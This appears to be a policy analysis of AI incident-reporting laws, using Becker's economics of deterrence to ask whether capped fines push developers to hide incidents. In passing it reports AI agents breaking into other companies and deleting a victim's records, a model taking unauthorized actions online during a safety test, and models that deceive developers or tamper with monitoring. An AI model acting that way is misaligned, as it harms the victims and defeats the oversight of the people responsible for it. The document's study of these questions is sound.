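The case for voluntary disclosure rests mostly on Anthropic's conduct in July. No American law appears to have required it to publish, and the victims it reached hadn't noticed anything, so it could probably have kept quiet. But it published in six days and urged other developers to search their own records. Within about ten days of OpenAI's announcement, the warning had reached at least two other companies, faster than any regulator is known to have acted. A company that expects a fine for every incident might let its lawyers handle more of the response.

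In September, Anthropic also withdrew its July description of the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the model's behavior. It wrote that it shouldn't have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. The later report disclosed that one model had deleted records on a victim's systems, which the July report didn't mention. Early disclosures are often incomplete, so a rule that encourages speed should also require updates, as NHTSA's crash reporting order does.

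The objection is that companies decide what to search for, which results are serious enough to mention and when to publish. The Google case supports this most clearly, since Google knew about three incidents and chose not to publish them. OpenAI's unpublished thresholds and the gap between Anthropic's September and October reports also support it. Companies may also become less open, because they were publishing at a time of intense public attention and Anthropic was publicly rebuked after it disclosed the false tip.

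Outsiders find some incidents without the developer's help. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Transluce found traces of OpenAI's agents on public websites. But the institute can report only on its own tests, and outside labs like Transluce can see only activity that leaves public traces.

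Independent reviewers could search more widely if developers let them. Anthropic agreed to give METR at least eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission for staff to share confidential information. OpenAI's reviewers had spent six days at its offices. If METR searched the files using its own method, it would also produce a second list of incidents that was more independent than one Anthropic could make.

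In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two other companies signed a White House accord that commits them to controls and audits. Auditors could ask each company which records it searched, how it searched them, how far back they went and what it considered too minor to disclose. Those answers wouldn't expose a victim's weaknesses, so a company could publish them even when it can't name the organizations involved.

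## How low odds of detection reduce a penalty

Suppose a developer finds an incident in its old records that California's SB 53 requires it to report, and believes that nobody outside the company knows. Reporting it would mean legal bills, questions from officials and perhaps bad publicity. The company would be fined for staying silent only if the state found out. How much that fine deters the company depends on its size and on the detection probability, the chance that a regulator learns of a reporting violation and can prove it. With fines as low as California's, a company that cared only about money would often do better to stay silent.

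### The expected penalty

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated breaking the law as a choice made under uncertainty. An offender gains something worth Y and, if convicted, suffers a punishment worth f. If the probability of conviction is p, the offender's expected utility is

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U stands for how much the offender values each outcome. In this model, people break the law when that sum is greater than what they could get by using their time and money in some other way.

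The sum is simpler for a company that cares only about the average amount of money it will end up with, which economists call being risk-neutral. Write G for what the company gains by staying silent and F for the fine. On average, silence pays whenever G is larger than p × F, the expected penalty. So a fine deters the company only if

F > G ÷ p

Becker's p is the number of convictions divided by the number of all offenses, including those nobody hears about. A regulator that wins nine of every ten cases it brings can still have a very low p.

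In this version, offenders keep the gain even when convicted. A company that stayed silent to avoid bad publicity might lose that gain, because it gets the publicity anyway when someone finds out. FindLaw gives a version in which the offender has the gain only if nobody catches them, and the fine then has to exceed G × (1 − p) ÷ p. When p is 0.1, that is nine times the gain instead of ten, so the choice of version makes little difference if detection is unlikely.

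In Becker's model, if offenders are risk-neutral, a government can halve the odds of conviction, double the fine and get the same deterrence with fewer police. The cheapest policy is then an enormous fine with a tiny chance of conviction. As reasons to doubt this, Becker noted that people with judicial experience generally believe the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, and that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict. The cheapest policy isn't available for AI developers in the United States, because legislators have capped the fines.

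### From an incident to a fine

Before a regulator can fine a company for an incident it kept quiet about, someone outside the company has to notice the incident. Someone then has to attribute it to that company's system, and the regulator has to prove that the company had a duty to report it and didn't. The probability that all of this happens, p, is the product of the probabilities of each step, given that the earlier steps have happened.

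Nobody has measured these odds for AI incidents. As an illustration, assume a 40% chance that an outsider notices, a 50% chance of attribution after that, and a 50% chance of proof after that:

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1

If a company has a 10% chance of being caught, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $100,000. If the company gains $5 million by staying silent, the fine would have to be more than $50 million to deter it.

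Different kinds of incident would have very different odds. All the probabilities in this table are assumptions.

| Incident | Noticed | Attributed | Proved | p | Expected value of a $1 million fine | Fine needed to deter a $5 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robotaxi hits a pedestrian | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | $450,000 | $11 million |
| An AI agent breaks into another company | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | $100,000 | $50 million |
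| A model deceives its developer during internal use | 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.025 | $25,000 | $200 million |

Outsiders would probably never hear about the deception in the last row. Attribution is certain in that row because, if they did hear, it would probably be from an employee, who would know whose model it was.

Doubling any one of the probabilities doubles p, so a government can start with whichever is cheapest to improve, which may well be the probability of proof. Legislators can replace a vague phrase such as "materially increased catastrophic risk" without hiring investigators. If that raised the probability of proof from 0.5 to 0.9, p for the break-in would rise from 0.1 to 0.18. Under the California Legislature's text, only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, so officials at the Office of Emergency Services who suspect a violation must persuade the attorney general to take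 the case.

Delay also reduces the present value of a fine. Honda's missing injury reports, for example, went back eleven years. For a company that values next year's money at 10% less than this year's, an expected penalty of $100,000 five years away is equivalent to one of roughly $60,000 today.

### What the ceilings can deter

The table applies the same assumed detection probability of 0.1 to the highest fine each law allows.

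| Law | Highest fine | Expected penalty if p is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $100,000 |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation | $100,000 |
| US vehicle safety law | About $139 million for a related series of violations | About $13.9 million |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | €1.5 million or 0.3% of turnover |

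The New York figure comes from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Even if California caught every violation, its maximum fine of $1 million would deter only violations that gain a developer less than that. The smallest developer the law can fine, with annual revenue just above $500 million, takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. Revenue isn't profit, but the fine would still hardly matter to a manager deciding whether to delay a product launch by a week.

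The state could try to count a cover-up as several violations. SB 53 separately penalizes failing to report an incident, making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and failing to follow the safety framework that each large developer must publish. A single cover-up might involve all three, for a maximum penalty of $3 million.

Repeated concealment is riskier than the single-incident calculation implies. If a developer hides ten incidents, each with a $1 million penalty and an independent 10% chance of discovery, the chance that at least one is discovered is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If investigators who find one then search the files and prove the other nine, the expected penalty is about $6.5 million, compared with $1 million if each discovery exposes only that incident. A regulator that finds one missing report therefore has a reason to demand all the records, as NHTSA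 eventually did with Honda.

The EU allows much larger fines, up to €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion. In principle, the maximum fine would deter that developer from seeking a €5 million gain even if the chance of detection were just under 1%. But the EU's AI Office had not fined anyone under these rules by early December 2026, and it could impose less than the maximum. If it fined the developer a twentieth of that amount, or €30 million, the expected penalty at a 10% chance of detection would be €3 million, less than the €5 million gained by staying silent.

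The EU act's best-known maximum fine, €35 million or 7% of turnover, applies to prohibited uses of AI, not to failures to report. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) lists it beside the fines that the British regulator Ofcom can impose on online services, which can reach £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Maximum fines tied to revenue rise as a company grows. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer that SB 53 can penalize, and that percentage falls as the developer's revenue grows.

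### When a company prefers to report

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell extended Becker's model in 1994 to offenders who can turn themselves in. A company reports if doing so costs it less than the expected penalty for silence, p × F. The government can therefore set the penalty for companies that report slightly below p × F. This preserves deterrence, because the offense costs about the same on average either way, and it saves the expense of searching for the companies that came forward.

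If the fine for silence is $50 million and the detection probability is 0.1, a company saves money on average by reporting if that costs less than $5 million. If the fine is $1 million, reporting has to cost less than $100,000. SB 53 doesn't fine developers for having a critical safety incident, which keeps the cost of reporting down. But a report still takes lawyers' and engineers' time, and the state may pass it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, whose questions the developer may then have to answer. A developer could easily spend $100,000 on reporting a single serious incident.

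Low odds of detection also limit what GovAI's proposed "safe harbor" can achieve. Forgiving a fine with an expected value of $100,000 is a small incentive to report, so the offer would attract more reports if the fine for not reporting were much larger.

Companies don't decide only by this calculation, and Becker's model includes a term for a person's willingness to break the law. Some managers will report because the law requires it. A purely financial model wouldn't easily predict Anthropic's voluntary disclosure in July. The model is more useful for identifying the companies whose honesty a law depends on, which is nearly all of them when the penalty is capped at $1 million.

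### How many violations come to light

No study has measured how often regulators detect AI developers' reporting violations. The closest research is on corporate fraud, where a company also hides something it has a duty to disclose.

In an early version of *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck and colleagues credited the SEC with revealing 6% of the known frauds. Auditors and the media each revealed 14%, industry regulators 16% and employees 19%. A later count put the employees' share at 17%, according to Whistleblower Network News' *University of Chicago researcher finds whistleblowers are best detectors of fraud* (2010). Before Congress tightened the rules with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, people whose job included finding fraud discovered 35% of the cases.

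In car safety, too, insurers, plaintiffs and reporters have often found problems before NHTSA did. But the fraud percentages can't give a value for p, because they cover only frauds that somebody found.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the Enron scandal to estimate how many frauds nobody finds. As Enron, an energy company, collapsed in late 2001, suspicion spread to every client of its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which had audited about a fifth of large listed American companies. These clients all had to hire new auditors, while journalists and investors searched them for similar frauds. The paper counts frauds that had begun before the scandal and compares how often they were discovered at former Andersen clients and at other companies.

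As an invented example, suppose fraud comes to light at 3% of the former Andersen clients and 1% of the other companies, and that fraud was equally common in both groups. Ordinary scrutiny then finds a third as much of the fraud as intense scrutiny does. Since even intense scrutiny misses some, ordinary scrutiny finds at most a third of the total.

The paper's best estimate from the real data is also about a third, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. Individual measures of misconduct give results between 29% and 52%. The method fails if Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other auditors' clients to begin with, but earlier accounting research found no sign that Andersen had been a worse auditor than its rivals.

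If regulators detected a third of AI reporting violations and could prove all of those, deterring a $5 million gain would take a $15 million fine. The true odds of detection and proof are probably lower for an incident inside an AI laboratory. The large listed companies in the research have outside auditors, investors who profit by exposing them, and lawyers who look for misstatements whenever the share price drops. Most of the frauds in the research were also allegations that ended in a settlement, while a regulator suing under SB 53 may have to prove its case. But a third is likely too low for a robotaxi crash on a busy street.

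Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that the searches after the Hugging Face attack turned up incidents nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. In that respect, the searches were a small version of the Enron episode. Ordinary monitoring had caught none of Anthropic's four break-ins. Four incidents at one company are too few to give a rate, and Anthropic did the searching itself, but the result gives little reason to assume that AI laboratories detect more than a third of their incidents.

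### Why 303 of 307 incidents were missing from company filings

Journalists have covered thousands of AI incidents, so researchers can check whether the companies involved told their investors about them. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, started with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on media reports. They could match 307 of these to 21 US-listed companies. For each matched incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports to the SEC over the following 12 months.

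| Most specific mention in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a lawsuit or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only a general warning about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Only 84 of the 278 general warnings covered both the type of technology and the type of harm involved. To test their search method, Chincholikar and Chawla read the full filings for 40 incidents with no specific mention and found nothing the search had missed. Allmendinger and colleagues got a similar result from a larger sample drawn from three databases, where companies themselves had reported 33 of 1,901 incidents (1.7%).

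Both papers warn against reading these figures as evidence of mass lawbreaking. Companies have to tell investors what a reasonable investor would consider important, which depends on how likely an event is to affect the company and by how much. A chatbot's false answer may seriously harm the person it concerns without affecting the value of Alphabet, which accounts for 86 of the 307 incidents. US law imposed no general duty to report AI incidents during the period, and the databases include allegations as well as established facts.

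A company may also have reported an incident somewhere else. For example, if Tesla, which accounts for 36 of the incidents, reported a crash to NHTSA on time but didn't mention it to investors, the study would still count the crash as missing from Tesla's filings.

The 1.3% figure is the share of publicly known incidents that companies went on to describe to investors. It isn't a detection probability, because every incident in the database had already come to light. For a regulator, it mainly means that securities filings would be a very poor second list for the kind of matching that can expose missing crash reports. Neither study's sample includes OpenAI or Anthropic, because both studies cover only companies that file with the SEC.

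The few incidents that companies did describe mostly involved large sums or formal legal proceedings. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had given general warnings about the relevant type of risk for 67% of incidents in which a system failed or came under attack, but for only 2% of those that harmed society at large, for instance through disinformation. They suggest that authorities could change this by fining companies for such harms, which would make the harms matter to investors, but an expected penalty of $100,000 would be too small to do that.

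*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, by Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, proposes adding an item for AI incidents to Form 8-K, which listed companies use to announce major events, and undoing 2012 changes that let large private companies avoid public reporting. There is some evidence that such publicity works, since injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. But the proposal would cover only incidents that matter to investors, so companies would probably still not mention a model that deceived its developer but did no expensive damage.

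### The incentive not to look

So far the company in these examples already knows about the incident. If it never discovers one, SB 53's 15-day clock never starts.

Suppose that reporting an incident costs a developer $5 million in work and lost business, that the incident has a 10% chance of coming to light whether or not the developer knows about it, and that exposure would also cost $5 million. If the developer never finds the incident, its expected cost is 10% of $5 million, or $500,000. What finding it adds to that cost depends on the fine:

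- **With a $1 million fine**, the developer does best to find the incident and say nothing. Its expected cost rises by 10% of the fine, or $100,000.
- **With a $50 million fine**, silence would cost $5.5 million on average, so the developer reports and pays $5 million. Finding the incident has cost it an extra $4.5 million.

The larger fine leads the developer to report what it finds, as Becker's formula implies, but it also gives the developer a much stronger reason not to find anything. Jennifer Arlen described a closely related problem in 1994. A company that is liable for its employees' crimes can police its staff, which prevents some crimes but makes the government more likely to learn about the rest. Beyond some point, a higher fine can lead the company to do less policing.

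Developers have good reasons to look for incidents even without a reporting law. A model that tampers with its monitoring is a problem for the company that relies on that monitoring, and finding the fault early may prevent a disaster that would cost far more than any report. A major developer is very unlikely to switch off all its monitoring to escape a reporting law. The incentive to look less is more likely to affect smaller decisions, such as how long to keep transcripts, how far back to search, and whether to investigate a strange alert. Two days of searching, at the reported daily cost of OpenAI's review, would cost as much as SB 53's highest fine.

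### Requiring companies to look

One remedy is to penalize developers for failing to look for incidents, whether or not one occurred. A law could specify which logs developers must keep, as GovAI proposes, and also how they must search them. An inspector can check at any time whether the logs exist and whether anyone has searched them. The chance of detecting that violation might be 0.9 instead of 0.1, so even if the maximum fine were only $1 million, the expected penalty would be $900,000.

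SB 53 contains the beginnings of such a rule. A large developer's published framework must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The state can fine a developer that doesn't follow its framework. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. But each developer writes its own framework, and a developer that promises only to "review logs as appropriate" will be very difficult to catch breaking that promise.

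Legislators could also count the reporting deadline from when a competent search would have found the incident. New York's "reasonable belief" test does this only in part, because the developer still has to learn the facts before the deadline starts to run. Under a "should have discovered" rule, a developer could not defend itself by saying it hadn't looked. Lawyers would then argue about what counts as a competent search, which is another reason to write minimum standards for logging and searching into the law.

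Auditors could test whether a company's searches for incidents work. An auditor might plant 20 harmless imitation incidents in a developer's logs without telling the monitoring staff, then count how many the staff find. If they find 12, the monitoring catches roughly 60% of incidents like those. This gives an estimate even where no second list of real incidents exists, though the planted incidents may be easier to spot than the actions of a model that is trying to hide. The White House accord already commits six AI companies to audits, but a government shouldn't expect too much from auditors alone, because auditors revealed only about one in seven of the known corporate frauds despite having access to the accounts.

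A lower penalty for companies that find and report their own incidents would fit well with any of these rules. Kaplow and Shavell's argument supports this discount, which directly reduces the penalty companies risk by looking for incidents. The discount shouldn't extend to a failure to keep logs.

### Lawsuits, lost permits and reputation

Cruise's penalties of about $2.1 million were a small part of what the October 2023 crash cost. General Motors reported a financial effect of about $478 million, according to Chincholikar and Chawla. The crash would have caused some of that even if Cruise had been candid, but a company deciding whether to stay silent would be foolish to consider only the fine. In research on fraud, Dyck and colleagues use an earlier estimate that a listed company loses 25% of its share value when a fraud comes to light, or $25 billion for a company worth $100 billion.

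An incident can also damage a company's reputation without being proved in court. A newspaper needs only to learn of the incident and connect it to the company. With the odds assumed for a break-in, the chance of exposure is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, which is twice the chance of a fine.

A company deciding whether to report still has to multiply these losses by the chance that someone finds out. If nobody notices the incident, there is no scandal, no plaintiff and no hearing about a permit. Keeping quiet can also protect the company's reputation. If the news alone would cost it $100 million and the chance of detection is 20%, reporting loses $100 million for certain, while silence has an 80% chance of losing nothing. Silence is then the worse choice only if being caught hiding the incident would cost more than an extra $400 million, four times the loss from the news alone. At 5% odds, the extra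 loss would have to be more than 19 times as large as the loss from the news.

Cruise may well have been in that position, because a human driver had caused the first part of the crash and regulators were angriest about what Cruise had left out. An AI developer whose model has done something alarming in an internal test is in a different position, because the news itself could be very damaging and the odds of exposure are low.

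The threat of losing a permit is also weaker for AI developers. Cruise needed California's permission to carry passengers without a driver, so the state could stop it within a day. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to get a permit before training or releasing a model, so the state has none to suspend. The EU can ask a developer to withdraw a model, but that does little if the developer never put the model on sale.

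The person who decides whether to report may not bear much of the loss from a penalty. Dyck and colleagues note that managers who own only a small part of a company may break the law even when the company loses more than it gains. A manager whose bonus depends on launching a model this month can reasonably expect to change jobs before anyone reads the logs.
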